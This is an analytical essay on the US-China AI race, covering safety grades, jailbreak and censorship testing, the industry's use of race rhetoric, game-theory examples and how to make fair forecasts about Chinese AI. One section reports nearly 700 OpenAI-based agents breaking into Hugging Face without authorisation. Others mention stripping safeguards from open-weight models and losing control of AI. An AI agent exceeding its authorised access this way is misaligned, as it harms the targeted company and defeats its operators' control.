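Some of that gap comes from the design of the test. CAISI left on the filters that American companies put around their models but added none to the Chinese models, because anyone who downloads a model would run it without them. The test fairly compares the products people can use, but it is a poor measure of how well each country's developers train their models. To isolate the effect of nationality, researchers would need to compare Chinese and American models that are either both open-weight or both closed.

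Even a perfect safety score would not prove that an open-weight model is safe, because users can remove its safeguards. Releasing the strongest models openly carries this risk whether the developer is in Beijing or California.

Still, DeepSeek and Z.ai work in the same country, under the same party and laws. If Chinese culture or communist rule were enough to make a model easy to jailbreak, GLM-5.2 should have failed as badly as R1-0528 did.

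### The American agents that broke into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had authorised them to attack a real company. Jailbreak tests do not measure this kind of failure, because they test whether a person can persuade a model to do something harmful.

OpenAI has the second-best grade in the safety index, so the incident shows that a good grade guarantees little. But it does not show that American laboratories are more dangerous than Chinese ones, because the most capable agents, run in large numbers, have more opportunities to do serious damage, and in 2026 the most capable models were American. To compare the countries, researchers would need to know how many agents each laboratory ran, what access the agents had and how often they exceeded it.

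Erich Grunewald, another participant in the discussion that Tomás B. started, thinks the world would be less likely to learn about warning signs from AI developed under Chinese Communist Party control, because the party censors the media. His example is the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Someone replied that leading laboratories in every country publish little, so they are "equally opaque". That is wrong about safety, since the reviewers gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information and DeepSeek a D-. On technical methods, DeepSeek is more open than Anthropic or OpenAI.

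The absence of a known Chinese incident on this scale is therefore weak evidence that there has not been one.

### Censorship and repression in China

The party-state already controls what Chinese models may say about politics. CAISI measures the effect by asking models about sensitive subjects and counting how often they agree with the party's talking points. In its 2025 test, according to Ticong, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

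With a larger set of questions, CAISI later found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. This pattern suggests that the censorship is aimed mainly at people in China, who are also its main victims, since someone trying to spread party propaganda worldwide would have paid more attention to Spanish and Arabic. Part of the difference may come from the model's training text, because Chinese websites are censored.

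Hartford complains that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. A fair test would include questions on which the US government has a strong official position, such as its wars, and count how often each model repeats that position. American models may well favour American views. But a bias required by law is much better evidence of how a government would use a more powerful system than a bias absorbed from training data is.

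The Chinese government's use of camps and intensive surveillance against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang is even stronger evidence. Better AI would make it cheaper to watch people and analyse what they say. A forecaster who expects the government to use advanced AI for repression at home is extrapolating from existing policy and doesn't have to rely on a theory of Chinese culture.

Repression at home is weaker evidence that the Chinese government would try to dominate other countries. JenniferRM, a forum participant, tries to make that case by also citing Tibet, Hong Kong and the threat to Taiwan, but the party claims all of these places as Chinese, as it does those on Aschenbrenner's similar list. A government with overwhelming power might become more ambitious, but this concern applies to the US government too.

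### Courts, newspapers and elections

Grunewald's second argument is that the government's power is less limited in China. In the United States, he writes, voters, courts, journalists and non-profits can all resist someone who tries to seize power with an early AGI. The Chinese Communist Party does not have total control over society, but it has far more of it than a Western government does.

Wagner adds that Americans can change their government every four years. He gives Donald Trump no more than 1.5 points out of three on a rough scale of decency and competence. He still prefers the United States because he thinks its political system could correct a bad start with AGI. This is a good argument because it does not depend on Americans being better people. It would also apply to an authoritarian government in Russia or Saudi Arabia, so it passes the swap test.

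But it depends on how much of the system survives the arrival of AGI. Courts and elections restrain a president partly because officials and soldiers can refuse to carry out orders. If AI did their work, a president could ignore a judge more easily. A company's leaders would also need oversight, since nobody elects them. A fair comparison is therefore between a particular American president and company and their Chinese counterparts when AGI arrives.

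Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, asked what life would be like for people like him under either system. American elections protect foreigners only indirectly, because foreigners cannot vote in them. The reviewers for the 2026 safety index criticised Anthropic for its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. The company does set limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. American officials have also accused leading Chinese companies of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. People in countries that either power might bomb have reason to care about the foreign policy of both.

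Tomás B. also suggested that China's leaders were more intelligent than America's and might therefore govern AGI better. JenniferRM replied that intelligence is reassuring only in someone who cares about you.

In the replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant expected the CCP to share the wealth from AGI more equally, because American productivity gains had gone mostly to the rich while workers' wages stagnated. Wagner answered that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has preferred investing in industry to giving consumers money. Both were predicting what leaders would do with far more wealth than any government has ever had, and current policy is only a rough guide to that.

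### A short lead and the loss of control

Grunewald also points out that hardly anyone gets to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China. A more realistic choice is between China reaching AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States and reaching it 3 to 6 months after. Even someone who is certain that Chinese control would be worse has to explain what would happen in the extra months. Those months could matter enormously if the first country to build AGI quickly gained a decisive strategic advantage, but they would matter much less if armies and companies took years to adopt the technology, as Jeffrey Ding expects.

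Loss of control changes the comparison more. An AI that no longer obeyed its developers would endanger people in both countries, and it would matter little which government had hoped to control it. A Chinese lead would be worse in this respect if Chinese developers were more careless, and the safety grades give that view some support. But a party preoccupied with holding power might be quicker to stop an AI that threatened it. That would require someone to report the danger, and officials in authoritarian governments often hide bad news from their superiors. A Chinese engineer who went to the press instead could expect punishment.

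Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a future led by the United States 80 points, one led by China 50, and one in which humans lose control of AI 0. Without a race, there is a 10% chance of losing control and, if humans keep it, an 80% chance that the United States leads. The expected value is

0.90 × (0.80 × 80 + 0.20 × 50) = 66.6.

Racing raises the chance of American leadership to 90%, but haste raises the chance of losing control to 15%:

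0.85 × (0.90 × 80 + 0.10 × 50) ≈ 65.5.

Racing is slightly worse, even for a person who strongly prefers American leadership. If that person gave a future led by China only 20 points, racing would be better, with a result of 62.9 compared with 61.2 without a race.

Researchers can use jailbreak tests, safety plans and accident reports as evidence about the chance of losing control, and the party-state's record as evidence about what a future under its leadership would be like. But no test can establish how many points that future deserves, because that depends on how much someone values political freedom compared with prosperity, and whether they value the freedom of foreigners as much as that of citizens. A Uyghur exile and a Kenyan farmer could agree on all the facts about both governments and still give that future very different scores.

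## How the race story is promoted and what it does

American technology companies have used the fear of losing to China to argue against safety laws, for military contracts, and on both sides of the debate over chip exports. *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu and two co-authors, examines the industry's part in the race narrative. Liu based much of Transformer's article on it. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

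### Who invoked China, and for what

The cases below come from Transformer and from *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an article by the law professor Gilad Abiri.

| Who used the argument | What they wanted | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | No strict limits on facial recognition, no break-up of Facebook | Freedom to run the business as before |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger military AI budget | Military contracts |
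| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047 | Lower costs for the AI companies it invests in |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More data centres, looser copyright rules, fewer state laws | Lower costs and more training data |
| Anthropic | Tighter export controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser export controls | Chip sales in China |

In his Senate testimony after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Zuckerberg said that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, when Facebook was courting the Chinese government, he went for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square.

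In its campaign against California's SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2024, while legislators were considering the bill, the best Chinese models were 14 months behind the best American ones on Epoch AI's index. Safety tests would have had to delay American companies by more than a year for China to take the lead. China also regulates its own companies. It has required algorithm filings and security assessments for public chatbots since August 2023, though its main concern is what the chatbots say. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but opponents had raised many other objections, so it is hard to tell how much the talk of China mattered.

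In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for an AI Action Plan. The document mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, according to Transformer. China is more relevant to some of these proposals than to others. If American courts stopped companies from training on copyrighted books while Chinese companies carried on, Chinese developers would have an advantage, though that does not settle what authors are owed. The argument against state laws is weaker, because a Chinese company that sold a chatbot in California would have to obey Californian law too. OpenAI's warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" fairly describes the State Council's 2017 target, but it is not evidence that China will meet that target.

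Other companies made similar requests. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. The AI Now Institute has found the race argument in disputes over antitrust and data privacy, where large technology companies want weaker rules, and over industrial policy, where they want more state support.

The companies also pay to reach voters. In 2025, the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Leading the Future, a political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

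Transformer shows who used the argument and who gained, but it gives weaker evidence that the argument changed government decisions. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale AI won large contracts. But the Pentagon had other reasons to spend more, because AI was improving quickly and Russia invaded Ukraine in those years. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump had been right, but DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order.

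The race argument sometimes fails. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said the country would lose the race without it, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

### Opposite policies from the same fear

Nvidia calls the export controls that Anthropic wants to tighten "misguided", and David Sacks agrees that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a stronger reason to make its own. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its Action Plan in July 2025. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the administration then angered national security experts by letting Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. In December Trump allowed exports of the better H200 for a 25% fee, and critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of "selling out" national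 security (Babic and Wong, *Fortune*, 2026).

Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about which policy would keep the United States further ahead. Each would profit from the policy it recommends, but that doesn't show which of them is right.

DeepSeek's history partly supports each side. It trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. Anthropic could point out that DeepSeek still needed American chips. Nvidia could answer that the restrictions taught Chinese engineers to manage with less. To settle the dispute, someone would have to estimate how much the controls slow Chinese training and how much they speed up the Chinese chip industry.

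American politicians disagree about how to beat China in AI. Senator Ted Cruz says the United States will do it by out-innovating China, without "European-style regulations". Many Democrats also want to beat China, but think well-designed safety rules would help.

Abiri argues that deregulation would make the United States safer only if a lead over China would last, safety rules would seriously slow American companies, and moving faster would improve security. He doubts all three. On the first, he cites figures showing that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But such percentages are a poor measure of how many months behind Chinese models are, and the lag was still several months in 2026. His argument about security is stronger, because a company that skips safety tests to gain a month may release a model that helps criminals or foreign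 hackers.

### What senators heard about China

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach looked for the industry's influence in Congress by analysing six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages into themes and found three beliefs that company representatives often expressed and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism", and most of the remarks about China fall under it.

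William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, warned them against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation. Gupta's argument weakens Dally's. If state control is as harmful as Gupta says, it probably handicaps Chinese developers, and Americans have less reason to fear that modest rules of their own would let China overtake them.

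Leach's method is suited to showing what kinds of arguments senators heard, but not how common they were, because Leach gives representative quotations and does not count how often each theme came up. China is also a small part of the study. Leach writes that technology industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, which overstates the industry's dominance. The appendix lists 21 witnesses and places only eight of them solely in the technology industry. Leach classes Yoshua Bengio as partly industry, but he is an academic who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

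### He and Heeks on the "AI cold war"

Some writers go further than a race and describe an "AI cold war". *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications that discuss this term, together with major policy documents, and traces it to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. It argues that people who speak of a cold war not only describe competition but also present the other country as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures, and encourage people to think about AI in military terms.

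He and Heeks present the cases for and against the term. The same AI can often serve both civilians and armies, and is much harder to keep inside a country's borders than a missile. The Chinese army has been preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare", while the Pentagon wants AI to give it "decisive superiority on the battlefield". Critics reply that the term exaggerates Chinese capabilities, benefits technology companies and defence contractors, and makes cooperation harder. Some accept that many people who use the term are sincere.

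The publications in the review date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't cover R1 or anything since. Some of the evidence that people exaggerate China's abilities is also weak. He and Heeks cite an index that ranked China 23rd for government readiness to use AI, but also a count that placed China second in notable AI models, with 15 to America's 61. A country that comes second in building models can be a serious competitor even if its government is poorly prepared to use them.

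### How a prediction of a race can cause one

The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, published in June 2026, collects essays by critics of the idea that AI is an arms race. They worry less about whether the idea is accurate than about whether it will become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

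To see how this could happen, suppose two governments must each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. The table gives made-up values for how good each outcome is for the government making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −10 |
| Race | 4 | −6 |

The best outcome is for both sides to hold back. Racing alone brings an advantage, but it is expensive and dangerous, so its payoff is only 4. The worst outcome is to hold back while the rival races.

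If the government thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival will race, the expected values are:

Hold back: 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*

Race: 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 4 − 10*p*

These are equal when *p* is 0.6, so racing is better when the chance is above 60%. At 50%, holding back is worth 0 and racing is worth −1. At 70%, holding back is worth −4 and racing is worth −3.

Suppose both governments start with an estimate of 50%, so both hold back and each gets 10. An adviser then persuades one of them that the chance is 70%, perhaps after reading too much into a phrase in a five-year plan. That government starts racing. The other sees the new data centres, raises its own estimate above 60% and starts racing too. Each now gets −6. The adviser can claim to have been right, and the prediction would score well, even though the rival was holding back until the prediction led the first government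 to race.

A forecast has this effect only when it moves an estimate across the threshold. In this example, raising the estimate from 10% to 30% would not change the choice. The choice also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. Someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage might think racing alone is worth 15. Racing would then be better whatever the rival did, and reassuring forecasts about China would make no difference. Someone who thinks two racing governments would probably lose control of AI might value that outcome at −12, worse than being left behind, in which case holding back would always be better.

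People who disagree about racing may therefore agree about what China is doing but not about the dangers of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, wrote that warning with two others. In January 2025 he had told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

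Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead over China would make AI safer, because the United States could use some of it for safety research at the critical moment. This would work only if the lead were long enough and the government chose to use it that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the Trump administration would do so, and points out that China might not wait quietly while the United States pulled ahead.

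### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, and the United States was ahead. A writer quoted by He and Heeks says that American officials based policy on this gap and an earlier "bomber gap", and that both proved "fictional".

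The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. The Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness in long-range ones, and then built enough long-range missiles to pass the American total around 1970. As in the two-player example, one side built more partly because of a mistaken estimate, and the other side responded.

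The false estimate probably made an existing arms race larger and faster, but the race had other causes too. Soviet leaders had wanted long-range missiles before Americans began to worry about a missile gap, and Kennedy kept building after he learned that there was no gap.

The missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and spy satellites helped correct it. Americans can test Chinese models to see what they can do. It is much harder to check whether the party-state intends to race to AGI, so a mistake about its intentions could last longer.

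### How China has reacted

The most direct evidence of a Chinese reaction to American rhetoric is an anecdote. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The two-player example would work this way in practice, because officials who think the Americans are racing have less reason to listen to advice to hold back. But the anecdote rests on one remark, and the participant had an interest in persuading Americans to change their language. China's own international action plan, published the same month, called for cooperation.

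Chinese leaders also use competitive language. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies, four years before Washington imposed its broad chip controls. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony". Abiri suggests that this competitive thinking helped soften China's rules on generative AI that year, when regulators dropped a plan to license every service in advance. He admits the evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders cannot see how officials decided. The officials may simply have wanted to help a weak economy.

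It is easier to show that China has reacted to American policy. Beijing has condemned the export controls as the product of a "cold war mentality" and promised to retaliate, and its Five-Year Plan makes domestic chips a priority. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. But the controls would have given China good reason to make its own chips even if Washington had never mentioned a race.

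The race narrative may still have influenced the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern about anyone misusing advanced AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to concern about China, and how this led to the October 2022 rules. If that account is right, the narrative affected China mainly through the policies Americans adopted because of it.

So far, the Chinese government has responded much more clearly by seeking self-sufficiency than by racing to AGI. This only partly fits the two-player example. Self-sufficiency is a sensible precaution against a hostile supplier, but it would also make it easier for China to join a race later.

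### Talks and joint research

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, citing *When the Chips Are Down*, warns that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and would encourage secrecy. Americans who propose cooperation already face political attacks. After Senator Bernie Sanders's panel with two Chinese scholars, the head of the American Edge Project said lawmakers who call for regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

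American and Chinese researchers have kept working together anyway. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found that they collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and that some of this work is on AI safety. Since 2017, the year Americans began to worry about an AI race, American researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. Most American safety research has no foreign co-authors, though, and there might have been more collaboration without the political tension.

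Race rhetoric does not rule out diplomacy between the United States and China. Around the time of the Sanders panel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was expected to lead talks with China, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. The two governments still announced their dialogue in September 2026.

It is less clear how much the dialogue has achieved, because Washington tightened its chip rules in November, three days before Trump met Xi. In the two-player example, talks help if they bring each side's estimate back below 60%. A promise to hold back is not enough, because a government that planned to race would make the same promise. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise, such as inspecting its largest data centres.

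### The danger of playing down a competitor

A government can also be too relaxed. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom He and Heeks cite, warned in 2018 that the United States might take its military superiority for granted, as Britain's Royal Navy did with the aircraft carrier. Britain pioneered the carrier, but the American and Japanese navies had overtaken the British by the Second World War.

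The two-player example also allows for this mistake. If the real chance that the rival will race is 80%, holding back is worth −6 and racing −4, so a government that holds back because it trusts a reassuring forecast does two points worse than if it had raced. If the real chance is 30%, holding back is worth 4 and racing 1, so a government that races because it trusts an alarming forecast does three points worse than if it had held back. With other values, trusting the reassuring forecast could easily lead to the larger loss.

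Critics of the race narrative need to be careful about what they deny. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence that Beijing was not racing to AGI in 2025 does not show that Chinese AI is weak or that the Chinese army has no use for it. A hospital or bank that took "there is no race" to mean that Chinese models were years behind would have been badly prepared by July 2026, when anyone could download models that were skilled at hacking.

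Governments can prepare for a strong competitor without racing. They can protect model weights from theft, test foreign models as soon as they appear, and help hospitals and banks fix flaws in their software. These measures would be useful whether or not China is racing, and they would give Beijing much less reason to believe that the United States is racing than an American Manhattan Project for AI would.

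## How to make a fair forecast about Chinese AI

Readers can check a fair forecast later, and it uses evidence that the forecaster would accept about any other country. The seven steps below are in the order a forecaster needs them.

### 1. Name the actor

Companies, ministries and party leaders want different things, so a forecaster should name which of them must act for the prediction to come true. Forecasters who skip this step often credit one actor with another's work. Anthropic, for example, urges Americans not to "make it easier for the CCP to catch up", although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train the models.

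ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* names specific people and companies, so readers can check details such as whether an official gave a particular speech. In one scenario, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang gives a speech in August 2026 implying that companies should share breakthrough models with ministries and large firms before releasing them. Z.ai then postpones a launch to test its new model.

The word "Chinese" needs a definition too. On the betting site Polymarket, *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31* defines a Chinese company by its headquarters, ownership and place in the Chinese technology industry. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, bet on whether anyone will carry out a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in China. One trader pointed out that a run by a Chinese company in Singapore or Malaysia would not count.

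### 2. Give a source for intent

A forecaster who writes that party leaders want AGI should cite a document or speech in which they say so. Without such a source, the forecaster is usually inferring that the leaders want AGI from China's ability to build it.

Kyle Chan testified to a congressional committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI throughout the economy. He cited the 2017 plan and the AI+ Initiative, so someone who disagrees with him can read the same documents. He discussed the army and security agencies separately.

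Manifold's *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027* turns intent into a question with an answer. It resolves to Yes if at least three of five signs appear by the end of 2026:

- a national AGI goal with a rough date;
- three statements by top leaders that treat AGI as likely and strategically transformative;
- a national AGI programme or commission;
- official measures against large-scale risks from AGI;
- a major use of state resources that officials justify by AGI.

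Ten traders put the chance at 40% in December 2025. A government that feared AGI might also produce the fourth sign, so a Yes would show that the leadership took AGI seriously, but not that it was racing.

### 3. Choose a measure and a date

Different measures give very different gaps, and a forecaster who has not chosen one can pick the most flattering afterwards. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, gives the best American model 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464 on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between pairs of answers. It describes the American lead as less than three percentage points, presumably because 39 is 2.6% of 1,503. But Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the percentage would shrink and the models would be exactly as good as before. The difference in points can be converted into the share of votes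 the American model should win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Voters would therefore prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. A DeepSeek model briefly matched the best American model on this leaderboard in February 2025, which never happened on Epoch's index that year.

The wording of the date also matters. FutureSearch, which publishes AI-related forecasts, thinks an open-weight model could briefly take first place in 2027 during a lull in closed-model releases. That would count under "at any time in 2027" but perhaps not under "on 31 December 2027".

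The question *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027* on the forecasting site Metaculus resolved to Yes after 37 forecasters had given it an 81% chance. Someone who took "frontier" to mean the best model in the world might have expected No.

### 4. Use Chinese-language sources

People who cannot read Chinese depend on what others choose to translate and how they translate it. One English version of the Five-Year Plan added the word "actively" to the half-sentence on general AI. When forecasters don't consult Chinese sources, every citation about Beijing's intentions leads to an English news story or an American official.

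Manifold's question about the party leadership settles borderline cases by the plain meaning of the Chinese text and by how several independent analysts read it. A forecaster who does not know Chinese could ask two people to translate the key sentence separately, without telling them the forecast. If the translations differ on the point that matters to the forecast, the sentence is weak evidence.

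### 5. Apply the swap test

Forecasters apply the test after gathering evidence because the test is whether that evidence would support the same conclusion about another country. Those who skip it may explain Chinese AI in ways they wouldn't accept for any other country, such as by citing Confucius's influence on data collection.

*China-AI forecasts*, a 2024 forum post, called it very unlikely that China could seriously challenge American and allied companies in the race to transformative AI without political reforms, probably including the rule of law. Its author might well say the same about Russia, so the claim shows no sign of prejudice. It may still be wrong, since the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and launched the first satellite without the rule of law.

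### 6. Write down what would prove the forecast wrong

*Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, opens by describing a contest over AI that "will shape the global balance of power for decades". That forecast is hard to test because almost any outcome would fit it.

In mid-2026, Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. Readers will be able to look up the score. Replying to a reader, one Sentinel forecaster also said that a shortage of chips could stop the trend.

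Forecasters should also decide in advance what to do about unclear results. Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035* (2024) resolves ambiguous cases to Yes, while Manifold's question about the party leadership leans towards No. Either rule works, but each makes one answer more likely, and the forecast probability should account for that.

### 7. Record the result and the direction of the error

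People who keep no record of their forecasts tend to remember the ones that came true. The record should include whether each error overestimated or underestimated China, because a Brier score does not show this.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that staff member Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, came 41st out of 413 in a survey of forecasts for 2025. He did worst, relative to other forecasters, on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, where he expected faster progress than occurred. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research and the other half concerned effects such as revenue and cyberattacks. His rank is therefore stronger evidence of skill at forecasting AI than of skill at forecasting China.

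### What existing forecasts say

Two more Metaculus questions address the gap directly. *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) asks about the American lead on three benchmarks, and *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asks about compute. The values below are the latest available.

| Where | Question | Forecast | Date of value |
|---|---|---|---|
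| Sentinel | Chinese model at 160 or more on Epoch's index by March 2027 | 73% (65–80%) | Mid-2026 |
| Polymarket | Chinese company alone at the top of Arena at the end of 2026 | 8% | May 2026 |
| Manifold | Training run of 10²⁶ calculations in China | 79–86% | May 2026 |
| Metaculus | American lead over the rest of the world on 1 January 2027 | 2.4 to 3.1 months | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | China has the largest model in 2035 | 25% (15–50%) | October 2025 |
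| Metaculus | Chinese lag in reaching 10²⁶ calculations | 11.6 months | July 2025 |

Most of these forecasts come from small groups. Only 14 people forecast the lag in compute and 17 forecast the largest model in 2035, though 101 forecast the American lead.

The 73% and 8% forecasts are compatible, because a Chinese model can reach a fixed score while an American one stays ahead. A newspaper could still cite the first as evidence that China is catching up and the second as evidence that it has no chance.

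A similar pair of forecasts from Sentinel was roughly consistent, although a reader first saw the later one as a delay. In April 2026 the group expected an open-source model as capable as Mythos around 15 December, and its later forecast was 73% by March 2027. The reader then noticed that the December date was closer to a 50% point than a 73% one. The April question also allowed a model from any country.

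### Whether the steps improve forecasts

In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested decomposition, which means splitting a hard estimate into easier ones. They gave 280 people ten problems. Decomposition made the estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but otherwise often made them worse. The arrival of AGI is uncertain too, but their subjects estimated quantities, not the chance of a future event.

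The evidence is better for training forecasters to use base rates, which are how often similar things have happened before. In a four-year forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. The training covered several techniques, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to base rates. For Chinese AI, a forecaster could start from the fact that no Chinese model led Epoch's index in 2023, 2024 or 2025. A common rule for small samples adds one success and one failure, which gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or a 20% chance that a Chinese model leads the next year. With only three years of data, that figure depends heavily on the rule.

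Regular scoring probably helps too. American weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, give very reliable probabilities. A forecaster who predicts AGI by 2032 may wait years for one result, which is a good reason to make shorter-term forecasts along the way. The swap test can expose a double standard, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes forecasts more accurate.

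### A worked example

For a Chinese laboratory to reach AGI first, by the end of 2032, it has to try at full scale, have enough compute, and get there before anyone else. A forecaster can estimate the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. All the inputs below are invented.

| Forecaster | A laboratory tries | Its compute suffices if it tries | It then arrives first by 2032 | Result |
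|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7% |
| Dismissive | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4% |

The alarmed forecaster's answer is almost 70 times the dismissive forecaster's, although no single input differs by more than a factor of five. Changing the middle forecaster's inputs one at a time shows which disagreement matters most.

| Input changed | With the dismissive value | With the alarmed value |
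|---|---|---|
| A laboratory tries | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Its compute suffices | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| It arrives first by 2032 | 2.4% | 12.0% |

The chance of arriving first moves the answer most, though the chance of trying is close behind.

The measured lag of several months is evidence about who will arrive first, but a forecaster can easily count it twice. Chinese laboratories are behind partly because they have fewer chips, and the second input already covers chips. The third input should reflect how well a Chinese laboratory would do with enough chips. Epoch estimates that Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. That suggests a well-supplied Chinese laboratory could be a serious competitor, though Moonshot benefited from coming later.

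The third input also depends on the chance that anyone builds AGI by 2032. If the alarmed forecaster puts that chance at 50%, even after a full-scale Chinese effort with enough compute, an input of 0.5 means that the Chinese laboratory is certain to win if AGI arrives by then. If the chance is 80%, the same input means that the Chinese laboratory wins in about 63% of the cases where AGI arrives by then. Two people with the same opinion of Chinese laboratories can therefore give very different answers because they disagree about how likely AGI is by 2032.

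The swap test is most needed for the dismissive forecaster's probability of 0.1. That forecaster should ask whether they would also give 0.1 to a South Korean laboratory with the same staff and enough compute, and explain any difference.

The first input concerns a laboratory, so the ambitions of Alibaba and DeepSeek are direct evidence. Chan's testimony about policymakers matters less, unless the laboratory would need state funding for the attempt. Evidence for the second input comes from Manifold, where traders disagreed about how soon anyone in China would train a model with 10²⁶ calculations. One trader who bet against it noted that DeepSeek V3, which the trader called the largest known domestic run, had used about 3 × 10²⁴, or one thirty-third as many. A confirmed run of 10²⁶ calculations would be a reason to raise the second input, though AGI might need far more.

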